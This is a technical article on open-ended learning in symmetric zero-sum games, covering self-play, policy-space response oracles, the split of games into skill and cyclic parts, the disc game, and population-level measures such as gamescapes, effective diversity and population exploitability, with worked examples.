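# Open-ended learning in symmetric zero-sum games, and whether self-play can generate an unbounded curriculum

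## Zero-sum games, self-play and the question of an endless curriculum

Open-ended learning in symmetric zero-sum games is a machine learning problem concerning programs that improve at a competitive game, such as chess, poker or StarCraft, by playing against other programs that are also improving. Each new opponent is a new exercise, so the opponents together form a curriculum. Researchers want to know whether such a curriculum can continue forever, or whether it eventually runs out of new exercises or starts to repeat itself.

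Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues at DeepMind formalized the problem mathematically in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). They started from the fact that many games have no single best player. In such games, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, so "get stronger" does not fully specify a goal.

### Games, mixtures and best responses

In this literature, an agent is a complete rule for playing a game. It specifies a move, or the probability of each move, for every situation that can arise. Many authors call it a "policy" or "strategy". In practice, the agent is usually a neural network whose play depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts.

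A two-player game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. It is symmetric when both sides have the same options and swapping the players only flips the sign of the result. Balduzzi and colleagues write the result of agent v against agent w as φ(v, w), so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). The value is positive when v wins, negative when v loses, and zero when they tie. If results vary from game to game, φ can stand for the probability of winning minus one half, so an agent that beats another 70 percent of the time scores 0.2 and its opponent scores −0.2. Chess can be made symmetric, even though White moves first, by having each pair of players meet once with each colour.

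Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show everything in one table. The entries are the payoffs to the player who picks the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player can also choose among the rows at random, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each. For example, a player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against that mixture, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors earns −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents.

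In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose each option a third of the time, neither can do better by changing. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium mixture is one that no agent beats on average, but it may not exploit a weak opponent. Someone who plays the equal mixture against an opponent who always picks rock will only break even on average, although paper would win every round.

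Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this safety. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game, which is the payoff a player can guarantee with perfect play, minus the strategy's payoff against its worst-case opponent. A symmetric zero-sum game has value zero, so exploitability is the amount a best response wins. It is 1 for always playing rock, 0.25 for the rock-heavy mixture above, and 0 for the equal mixture.

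Exploitability is an absolute measure, whereas match results only rank players relative to one another. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that this ranking can depend on who else is in the pool. But exploitability can give strong and weak agents the same score. A strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent could memorise is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns. Exploitability is also hard to compute, because an exact calculation must cover the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with roughly 10^14 decision points, and intractable for Go, which has approximately 10^170. For large games, researchers instead train an opponent to beat the agent and record how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability,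 because a better-trained opponent might win more.

### Learning from games against oneself

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome. The learning method then adjusts the agent to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In a board game, the reward usually comes only at the end, so the method also has to decide how much credit each earlier move deserves.

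If the opponent's play stays fixed, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train an approximate best response. However, this does not explain where opponents come from. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The player soon discovers that lining the edge is optimal and then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who answers each black stone with a white one turns the task into Go, which has occupied people for millennia, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the other player.

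In self-play, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. The attraction is that a copy is always about as good as the agent, which keeps the learning signal strong. Under the Elo model, the rating system used in chess, the probability p of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference between two players' ratings. The slope of that curve is proportional to p(1 − p), and a gradient-based learning method needs the slope to detect which small changes to the weights are improvements. Between equals, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When the agent wins or loses 99 percent of its games, it is about 0.01, so the learning signal is about 25 times weaker.

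The idea had its first great success in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. Its weights were random at the start, and it played so badly that games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed enemy pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions also received hand-designed descriptions of the position, and one lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. Experts had played the same bold move on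 certain opening rolls for three decades, but they largely dropped it after the program's analysis favoured another.

Tesauro cautioned that backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play. The dice lead to varied positions even if the players don't seek them out, and pieces move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random play eventually produces a winner and a reward. In a game without dice, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

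DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that a program could get past this obstacle. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and a network with random weights. It played itself, scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, with noise added to its choice of moves to keep it exploring. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller evaluation of 1,000 games against Stockfish, in which the program won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

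These results encouraged large claims. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle, block and take penalty kicks, and argued that self-play supplies a perfect curriculum because an equal opponent is the right challenge at any level of skill. However, their experiments needed some help at the start, because a simulated humanoid that cannot yet walk will almost never win by accident, even against an equally helpless opponent. So for the first 10 to 15 percent of training they added rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased these out in favour of the reward for winning.

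### Which test to take

Balduzzi and colleagues open with a story about two Cambridge tutors in the nineteenth century. One says he teaches the smartest boy in Britain, and the other replies that he teaches the best test-taker. The smart boy was Lord Kelvin or James Clerk Maxwell, depending on who tells the story. The other boy came top in the examination and has been forgotten. The team compares modern learning algorithms to the second boy. Given a clear objective, the algorithms often find a good solution, but somebody still has to choose the objective, and it is not obvious how to do that in games with no best player. The team thought that research had concentrated on beating a given set of opponents and had neglected producing new ones worth beating.

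In a game, choosing a test means choosing an opponent. Fixing the opponent w in φ(v, w) gives a function that scores any agent v by its result against w. Every agent can therefore serve as a test for the others, and a mixture of agents can serve as a test with several parts.

This gives the paper its sense of "open-ended". A learning algorithm is open-ended if it poses and masters a sequence of objectives, instead of optimising a single one that somebody specified beforehand. Self-play qualifies, since each agent sets the objective for its successor. But the definition is a modest one: it concerns where the objectives come from, and requires nothing about whether they are new or hard. Self-play in rock-paper-scissors could meet it by moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, a curriculum that Leibo and colleagues liken to something endlessly chasing its own tail. (Later definitions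 ask that a system's products remain both novel and learnable.)

So it helps to break the idea of an endless curriculum into separate questions:

- Does training keep producing new opponents?
- Do the agents keep getting stronger?
- Does their skill carry over to other tasks?

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and the answers can come apart. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle each agent may be a freshly trained network that differs in detail from all its predecessors, yet the population poses the same three problems over and over and nobody becomes harder to beat. The reverse can happen too. Suppose every agent has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the best agent is then the same whichever opponent one trains against, so in principle strength could grow with a curriculum of exactly one opponent. (In practice an opponent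 that has fallen far behind gives little learning signal, as the Elo calculation shows.)

A rising rating curve is evidence of an agent's strength within one game, not of whether its skill transfers to other games. AlphaZero used one algorithm, with nearly the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, which is good evidence that the training method is general. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so their results do not test whether an agent's skill at chess helps it play shogi. Their later account conceded that AI systems highly skilled at a specific task often fail when the task changes even slightly.

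### The training loop

Most methods in this field are versions of one loop, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues set out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" is a procedure that finds an exact or approximate best response. For a symmetric game, the loop has five steps.

1. Keep a population of agents. At the start it may contain a single agent that moves at random.
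2. Evaluate the agents by playing them against one another, and enter the results in a table like the one for rock-paper-scissors, with whole agents in place of single moves. This is the evaluation matrix.
3. Use the table to choose opponents, by giving each agent in the population a probability of appearing in the next round of training.
4. Train an agent against that mixture, usually with reinforcement learning, until it approximates a best response.
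5. Add the new agent to the population and return to the evaluation.

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) reduces the cycle to three phases: complete (fill in the missing results), solve (work out the mixture of opponents) and expand (enlarge the population). *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fits ordinary self-play into a similar scheme. In the simplest form of self-play, all the probability in step 3 goes to the latest agent.

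Rock-paper-scissors shows how much that choice matters. If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper, so paper joins. If the loop then trains against the Nash equilibrium of its population, it puts all the weight on paper, because paper beats rock, and scissors joins next. With all three present, the equilibrium is an equal mixture, and no response beats it on average. The loop therefore stops after two additions with an unexploitable mixture, whereas simple self-play from the same start would cycle indefinitely. In a large game, a halt is harder to interpret because step 4 only approximates a best response. There may be no better response, or training may have missed one.

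Evaluating the agents also imposes a practical limit. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 distinct pairings, and estimating the expected result of each may take many games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing these games as the part of the procedure that uses the most computation.

The supply of challenges can therefore fail if the agents in the population are too similar, the score rewards the wrong thing, the chosen opponents leave nothing to improve on, or the training is too weak to find an improvement that exists. None of the five steps changes the rules of the game. If there is nothing left to learn in the game, better opponents will not help, and new problems have to come from a different game.

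## How a game divides into skill and cycles

Self-play makes steady progress in some games but cycles without overall progress in others. Most games have elements of both. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a game of pure skill, in which ratings alone determine the outcome, and a game of pure cycles, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out. The proof uses little more than averages, but the result is easy to overinterpret because the split depends on which agents are included in the average.

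### Networks as players

The rules of Go specify only the legal moves and who wins. To study how neural networks learn to play, Balduzzi and colleagues treat the choice of a whole network as a single move. Let W be the set of all weight settings that some network architecture allows. A functional-form game is the function φ(v, w) from the previous section, where v and w are now weight settings in W. Weights vary continuously, so v can be changed by small amounts. The gradient is the direction of change that raises φ(v, w) fastest, and most training methods try to follow it.

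Under this definition, the network architecture is part of the game. The rules of Go give one functional-form game for small networks and a different one for large networks, and W excludes any strategy that no setting of the weights can produce.

If P is the probability that v beats w, there are two common ways to turn it into φ. One is to subtract a half, as in the previous section. The other is to take the log odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Both change sign when the players swap, but they can disagree about whether margins add up. Suppose A beats B in 75 percent of games, B beats C in 75 percent, and the Elo model holds. Odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so A beats C in 90 percent. In log odds the margins add exactly: 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. With a half subtracted they do not, since 0.25 + 0.25 is 0.5 and the true figure is 0.4. (Log odds have their own drawback, which is that an agent that always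 wins has an infinite score.)

### Ratings, and the fading signal from weak opponents

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if there is a rating function f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). This is stricter than the everyday sense, in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three-player games that are transitive only in the everyday sense. For example, player 1 might beat each of the others 55 percent of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95 percent of the time. Player 1 is the favourite against both opponents, but Elo gives player 2 the higher rating. This is because Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed, and over one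 game against each opponent, player 1 averages 1.10 wins and player 2 averages 1.40.

Monotonic games are a slightly wider class, in which φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)) for some increasing function σ. The Elo model with a half subtracted is of this kind, and its σ is an S-shaped curve. By the chain rule, the gradient for an agent v training against w is

σ′(f(v) − f(w)) · ∇f(v).

The second factor is the direction that raises v's rating fastest, and it does not depend on the opponent. Training against any opponent therefore moves v in the same direction, and the choice of opponent affects only the size of the gradient, through the slope σ′.

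Against a fixed weak opponent, that slope shrinks rapidly as the agent's lead grows. The 25-fold loss of signal in the earlier Elo calculation corresponds to a lead of about 800 points on the chess scale, and each further 400 points reduces the signal by roughly another factor of ten. Measuring in log odds would keep the gradient constant in theory, but an agent 1,200 points ahead loses about one game in a thousand, so estimating its log odds takes a very large number of games.

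Self-play avoids this by keeping the rating gap near zero. It also makes lasting progress in these games, since an agent that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating and therefore beats all the earlier agents too. In a game with cycles, an agent can beat its predecessor and still lose to an earlier agent.

### The decomposition theorem

A game is cyclic if ∫φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every agent v, meaning that every agent's average result is zero. The integral averages over opponents, so it requires a probability measure on W, which sets how much each agent counts. In a finite population, agents are usually weighted equally. Rock-paper-scissors is then cyclic, because each option wins once, loses once and ties with itself.

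The theorem states that any functional-form game is a transitive game plus a cyclic one. The proof takes four steps.

1. Rate every agent by its average result, f(v) = ∫φ(v, w) dw.
2. These ratings average to zero. Their average is ∫∫φ(v, w) dv dw, and swapping the names v and w turns this number into its own negative, so it must be 0.
3. Let the transitive part be t(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).
4. Let c = φ − t be the remainder. Averaged over w, φ(v, w) gives f(v), and t(v, w) gives f(v) − 0. The difference is zero for every v, so c is cyclic.

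The split is unique for a given measure. If φ had two different splits, their transitive parts would differ by a non-zero game that was both transitive and cyclic. But if a transitive game g(v) − g(w) is also cyclic, then g(v) equals the average of g for every v, so g is constant and the game is zero everywhere.

The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. The inner product of two games multiplies them pair by pair and averages the results: ⟨φ, ψ⟩ = ∫∫φ(v, w)ψ(v, w) dv dw. For the two parts this is ∫f(v)[∫c(v, w) dw] dv − ∫f(w)[∫c(v, w) dv] dw, and both integrals in brackets are zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the mean square of φ is the mean square of t plus that of c, so it is meaningful to say what share of a game is skill.

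(The inner product printed in the 2019 paper's appendix is a slip. It gives the two games separate variables, so it factors into ∫∫φ times ∫∫ψ. Each factor is zero by antisymmetry, which makes every pair of games orthogonal, and even makes each game orthogonal to itself. The theorem survives with the ordinary product, whose finite version Balduzzi and colleagues had used in 2018.)

A game with three agents illustrates the theorem. Agent 1 beats agent 2 by 2, agent 2 beats agent 3 by 2, and agents 1 and 3 tie. Each agent's rating is its unweighted average result against all three agents, including itself, which gives (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3 for agent 1, (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0 for agent 2, and (0 − 2 + 0)/3 = −2/3 for agent 3.

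| Pairing | Result | Skill part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 against 1 | 0 | −4/3 | 4/3 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 4/3. The squares of the results add up to 8. The skill part contributes 8/3 and the cyclic part 16/3, so this game is one-third skill.

In this example, no agent loses to a lower-rated one, but agents 1 and 3 tie. Going by ratings, agent 1 should win comfortably, and the cyclic part cancels that win. So a large cyclic part doesn't by itself prove that there is a cycle of wins. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that three agents cannot form such a cycle if the cyclic share is a third or less. A short calculation shows that a cycle is certain if the share is above two-thirds. The share in this example is exactly two-thirds.

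### Where the theorem came from

The result adapts a method for ranking films and web pages. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) wanted to turn many people's pairwise preferences into a single ranking and to detect when no sensible ranking exists. They drew each item as a point and each average preference as a flow along the line between two points. They then used a decomposition from physics to separate the flow that runs downhill from the flow that circulates. The downhill part gives each item a score, and the differences between these scores are the best least-squares fit to the preferences. The larger the remainder, the less reliable the scores.

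A perfect ranking exists exactly when preferences sum to zero around every loop. Similarly, currencies have consistent prices exactly when no loop of trades, such as dollars to euros to yen and back to dollars, makes a profit. In the three-agent game, the sum around the loop is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, which the decomposition divides evenly, assigning 4/3 to each pairing.

Most people have seen few films, so film ratings have gaps. These gaps allow a third component, which is inconsistency around a long loop that contains no complete triangle. This component vanishes when every pair has a result. A functional-form game assigns a number to every pair of agents, so it needs only two components. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) applies the same mathematics to games that need not be zero-sum. It splits them into three components, one of which changes the players' payoffs without changing what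 any of them should do.

### The disc game

Rock-paper-scissors has only three options, which leaves no room for gradual improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use a continuous version called the disc game. An agent is a point in a disc centred on the origin, v = (v₁, v₂), and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v round to w. An agent beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise of it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Its largest win is against an opponent a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Two agents on a line through the centre tie, and an agent at the centre ties with everyone. If agents are spread evenly over the disc, their average position is the centre, so every agent's average result is zero and the game is purely cyclic. Three agents spaced equally on a circle around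 the centre play rock-paper-scissors.

Any evaluation matrix can be written as a sum of disc games in which each agent has one position per disc. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) used this decomposition to interpret the cycles in particular games. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, the method identified the trade-off between bluffing and calling. From the results of Pokémon battles alone, it recovered clusters that matched the creatures' types.

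Adding a disc game to a rating system can also correct its predictions. In tests that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed in 2018, version A of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat version B in 70 percent of games, B beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat A in 60 percent. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. With a single disc game added, the ratings predicted the right favourite in all three.

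In a transitive game, the best direction for v to move is ∇f(v), which depends only on v, whereas in the disc game it is (w₂, −w₁), which depends only on the opponent. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) proved that essentially every symmetric zero-sum game can be redescribed so that the direction of improvement depends only on the opponent, and that the redescribed game is a sum of disc games. It also proved that only transitive games can have a direction of improvement that does not depend on the opponent, however the agents are described.

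### Self-play going round in circles

Suppose self-play in the disc game starts with agent 0 at (1, 0), and each agent produces the next by taking a gradient step of size 0.1 against a copy of itself. The step moves an agent from (v₁, v₂) to (v₁ + 0.1v₂, v₂ − 0.1v₁), so agent 1 is at (1, −0.1) and agent 2 is at (0.99, −0.2).

Each agent beats the one before it by 0.1 times the square of the older agent's distance from the centre. Each step also turns the agent's direction clockwise by arctan 0.1, or about 5.71 degrees, and multiplies its distance from the centre by √1.01, or about 1.005. Half a turn takes about 31.5 steps.

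| Agent | Total turn | Result against predecessor | Result against agent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 16 | 91.4° | +0.12 | +1.08 |
| 31 | 177.0° | +0.13 | +0.06 |
| 32 | 182.7° | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 48 | 274.1° | +0.16 | −1.27 |
| 64 | 365.5° | +0.19 | +0.13 |

Although the game involves no skill, each agent beats its predecessor, and agent 32 loses to agent 0 after 32 consecutive improvements. Someone who tested each agent only against its predecessor would never notice this loss. A full tournament among agents 0 to 31 would also miss the cycle, because the later agent wins every match and the agents appear to have a perfect order of strength.

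Bertrand and colleagues explain when agents in a disc game stop having a consistent order of who beats whom. The order holds as long as a rubber band stretched round the agents would leave the centre outside. Once the centre is strictly inside the band, a cycle runs through all of the agents. Here the path has to go more than halfway round before the band encloses the centre, which first happens when agent 32 is added.

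The agents are in fact getting slightly worse. In a disc of radius R, the best response to an agent at distance r from the centre wins by rR. The only unexploitable agent is the one at the centre, and each step of self-play leads about half a percent further from it. (Eventually the path reaches the edge of the disc and has to follow it round.)

Smaller steps reduce the outward drift without stopping the rotation. Biologists see the same pattern in the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which types that do better than average become more common. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues review results showing that in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy, the population circulates at a constant distance from equilibrium if time is continuous, and drifts away if time moves in steps. The average over the whole history does converge, which is one reason to keep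 old agents.

### What the split leaves open

The theorem needs a probability measure on agents, which Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note is "not prescribed by the game", so the user has to choose one. Changing the measure can change the answer completely. If rock has weight one half and paper and scissors a quarter each, as in the rock-heavy mixture of the previous section, rock-paper-scissors gains a skill part, with paper as the strongest player.

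Balduzzi and colleagues warned in 2018 that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats can similarly inflate the agent's rating. In the three-agent game above, a second copy of agent 3 raises agent 2's rating to 0.5, level with agent 1. With a third copy, agent 2 leads by 0.8 to 0.4, although it still loses to agent 1 by 2. This matters for neural networks because no probability distribution over agents is obviously the right one to use. A uniform distribution over all possible weights would consist mostly of networks that play nonsense, while using the agents that training happened to produce makes the ratings depend on the training method.

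Training also tends to produce agents that resemble one another, which biases the split towards skill. Cebra and Strang studied populations clustered around a single point in the space of agents, in games where results vary smoothly. If the self-play gradient at that point is not zero, halving the spread of the population divides the skill part (in mean square) by four and the cyclic part by at least sixteen. Similar agents therefore look almost perfectly ranked, whatever the game is like as a whole. But cycles can persist at any scale if the population is clustered around a point where the gradient is zero, such as an equilibrium in the interior of the space. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) had reached a related conclusion about tournaments, that competition is more transitive when an agent's result against one opponent predicts its result against another well.

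Even with an agreed measure, knowing that a game is mostly skill does not determine how to train for it. For example, the disc game on a disc of radius 1 can be given an added skill term, 0.9(v₁ − w₁), which rewards being further to the right. With agents weighted evenly, skill then makes up 76 percent of the game by mean square, and the top-rated agent is (1, 0). But (0, −1) beats that agent by 0.1, and the agent that nobody beats is (0, −0.9), whose rating is exactly average. Self-play in very small steps from the top-rated agent moves clockwise along the edge of the disc to the bottom, then loops around (0, −0.9) indefinitely.

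So training to maximize the rating f would find an agent that others can beat, and self-play would not settle on the unbeatable agent. Getting a high average result and being hard to beat are different goals, and the decomposition offers no way to choose between them. In a purely cyclic game, every agent has the same rating, so ratings give no basis for preferring one agent to another. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured whole populations instead of scoring agents individually.

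## Measuring the strength and variety of a population

Rock, paper and scissors are equally weak as individual agents, but a player who has all three can choose among them at random and, on average, lose to nobody. A score for single agents doesn't capture this advantage. It also cannot show progress in a cyclic game, because losses against some opponents cancel any gains against others.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two measures, one of how well a population performs against another and one of how varied a population is. Both use the table of results between agents.

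### Gamescapes

In the evaluation matrix A of a population of n agents, the entry in row i and column j is φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), the result of agent i against agent j. Each row has n numbers, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A mixture of agents is also a point, the weighted average of its members' rows. The empirical gamescape is the set of points for all possible mixtures.

In rock-paper-scissors the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the gamescape is the triangle with those three corners. The equal mixture is at (0, 0, 0). A mixture is an equilibrium of a population exactly when its point in the gamescape has no negative coordinate, because it then does not lose to any member of the population.

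The functional gamescape extends the construction to every agent that the network architecture allows. Each agent's row becomes a function that gives the agent's result against every possible opponent. Nobody can compute this for infinitely many agents, so the empirical gamescape serves as a substitute.

In a transitive game, a higher-rated agent does better than a lower-rated one by the same amount against every opponent. The gamescape is then a line segment with the best agent at one end, and training only has to move agents along it. In a cyclic game, the gamescape has at least two dimensions.

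A gamescape also deals with duplicate agents better than an average does. Suppose the population has two copies of scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scissors (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors (copy) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same point, so the gamescape still has three corners. Dropping the fourth coordinate turns the new triangle into the original, and repeating the third coordinate reverses this. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for any redundant agent, meaning one whose results match those of some mixture of the others. In the previous section, by contrast, adding copies of a weak opponent could change which agent had the highest average rating.

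The two triangles are the same except for stretching. The copy increases the triangle's area from about 2.6 to about 3.4, so a larger area does not by itself mean that a population has learned anything.

Insensitivity to copies is useful outside games too. Nash averaging, a method from 2018 that rates each agent by its result against an equilibrium mixture, has the same property. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that this lets evaluators of language models include many overlapping tasks without first removing repeats. But the property depends on the game being zero-sum. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a counterexample in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose heavily if neither swerves. Duplicating the option of driving straight changes the equilibrium the method selects, and therefore the ratings.

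A gamescape needs at most as many dimensions as the rank of the evaluation matrix, which is the number of rows left after removing any that are weighted sums of the others. Rock-paper-scissors has rank two, with or without the extra scissors. A transitive game also has rank two, although its gamescape is only a segment. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted four populations of 40 agents each, and one or two dimensions were enough for all of them.

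They also state that the longest cycle in a game sets a minimum for the dimension, since n agents in a cycle have rank n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even. This is true if non-neighbouring agents in the cycle tie, but not in general. For example, forty agents spaced evenly around the edge of the disc game form a cycle of length 40, since each beats the next, but they fit in two dimensions. Rank therefore measures the number of independent kinds of strength and weakness, which can differ from the number of agents in a cycle.

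### Comparing two populations

To compare populations P and Q, let one player choose agents from P and the other choose from Q. Put the results in a table A with a row for each agent in P and a column for each agent in Q. If p and q are the two players' equilibrium mixtures, the relative population performance is

v(P, Q) = pᵀAq = Σ Aᵢⱼpᵢqⱼ,

which is the average result when both sides choose their mixtures as well as they can. The value is the same for every equilibrium. If ratings decide the game, it reduces to the result between the best agent in P and the best agent in Q.

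Under this measure, adding agents to a population never makes it worse, provided that its owner chooses the mixture well. If every mixture available to P is also available to Q, then Q does at least as well as P against any third population, because Q's owner can always choose the mixture that P's owner would have chosen. Single agents in a cyclic game have no way to change that carries the same guarantee.

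However, two populations can tie and still differ in an important way. In the disc game, three agents spaced equally on a circle of radius 0.48 play rock-paper-scissors, and each win is worth 0.2. Three agents at the same angles on a circle of radius 1.07 play the same game, but each win is worth 1. An equal mixture of either trio behaves like the agent at the centre, which ties with everyone. Each population can therefore guarantee a tie, so their relative performance is zero.

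Now suppose that both populations face an opponent who always plays the low-stakes rock. The best agent in the low-stakes population wins by 0.2, while the best in the high-stakes population wins by about 0.45. If the opponent always plays the high-stakes rock instead, the margins are about 0.45 and 1, respectively. The high-stakes population wins by more against a predictable opponent, but the direct comparison doesn't show this because neither owner has any reason to play predictably.

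### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues' second measure picks up the difference. Let p be an equilibrium mixture of a single population with evaluation matrix A. Its effective diversity is

d(P) = pᵀ⌊A⌋₊p = Σ ⌊Aᵢⱼ⌋₊pᵢpⱼ,

where ⌊x⌋₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This replaces every loss in the table with zero. Without that step the sum would always be zero, since each win in the table is someone else's loss.

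In rock-paper-scissors every agent has probability 1/3, so each pairing has weight 1/9. Three of the pairings are wins, so the effective diversity is a third of the stakes. It is about 0.07 for the low-stakes population and 0.33 for the high-stakes one. These numbers measure how heavily the population's best agents beat one another, which indicates how well they could exploit an opponent that played like one of them. (They also depend on the units of the payoff, so they are comparable only within one game.)

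Agents outside the equilibrium do not contribute to effective diversity. The measure is meant to exclude agents that have different parameters but get the same results, and agents that only lose in new ways. A population of rock and paper has an effective diversity of zero, because its equilibrium is paper alone. Adding scissors raises the diversity to 0.33.

The same rule can make effective diversity fall when a population improves. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that beats each of the others by 0.4. Adding that option gives the population a single best agent and lowers its effective diversity from 0.33 to zero. Changes in effective diversity therefore do not reliably show whether a population is improving or declining.

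### Interactions that nobody has observed

All these calculations use only the results of existing agents. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is worthless, since it loses to paper and beats nothing. Once scissors is added, rock is needed to beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that any agent that looks dominated may be part of a cycle that has been only partly observed. Without further assumptions about φ, the empirical gamescape does not support strong conclusions about the functional gamescape.

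They compare this to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot know what it would have gained from actions it never tried. They suggest that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover the missing dimensions, though this could take a long time in a large game.

Two agents with the same results against everyone in the population occupy the same point in the empirical gamescape, even if one of them would do much better against an opponent that has not yet appeared. The main objection to gamescapes is based on this possibility.

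### Population exploitability

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, ask why a larger gamescape should bring a population any closer to an equilibrium of the full game. To answer this they define population exploitability. For a symmetric game it is

PE(P) = min over mixtures σ of P of [max over all agents v of φ(v, σ)].

Population exploitability is the most that an ideal opponent, who may use any agent in the game, can win against the least exploitable mixture of agents in P. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1 for the population {rock} and 1/3 for {rock, paper}, reached by playing paper two-thirds of the time. With all three options it is 0. It is zero exactly when some mixture of the population is an equilibrium of the full game.

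The new measure is closely related to the 2019 one, because it equals the relative performance of the population of all possible agents against P. Other researchers had also arrived at it in different ways. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, and *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) argues for an equivalent score that dates from 2010.

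Wang and colleagues worried about the common shortcut of scoring a population by the mixture its own training method uses. In one of their examples, two methods produced the same two agents. One method used an equal mixture, which loses 1.5 to its best response, and the other used the equilibrium of the game restricted to those two agents, which loses 2. The first method therefore looked better, although the populations were identical. The least exploitable mixture of the two agents loses about 1.22, which is the same for both methods.

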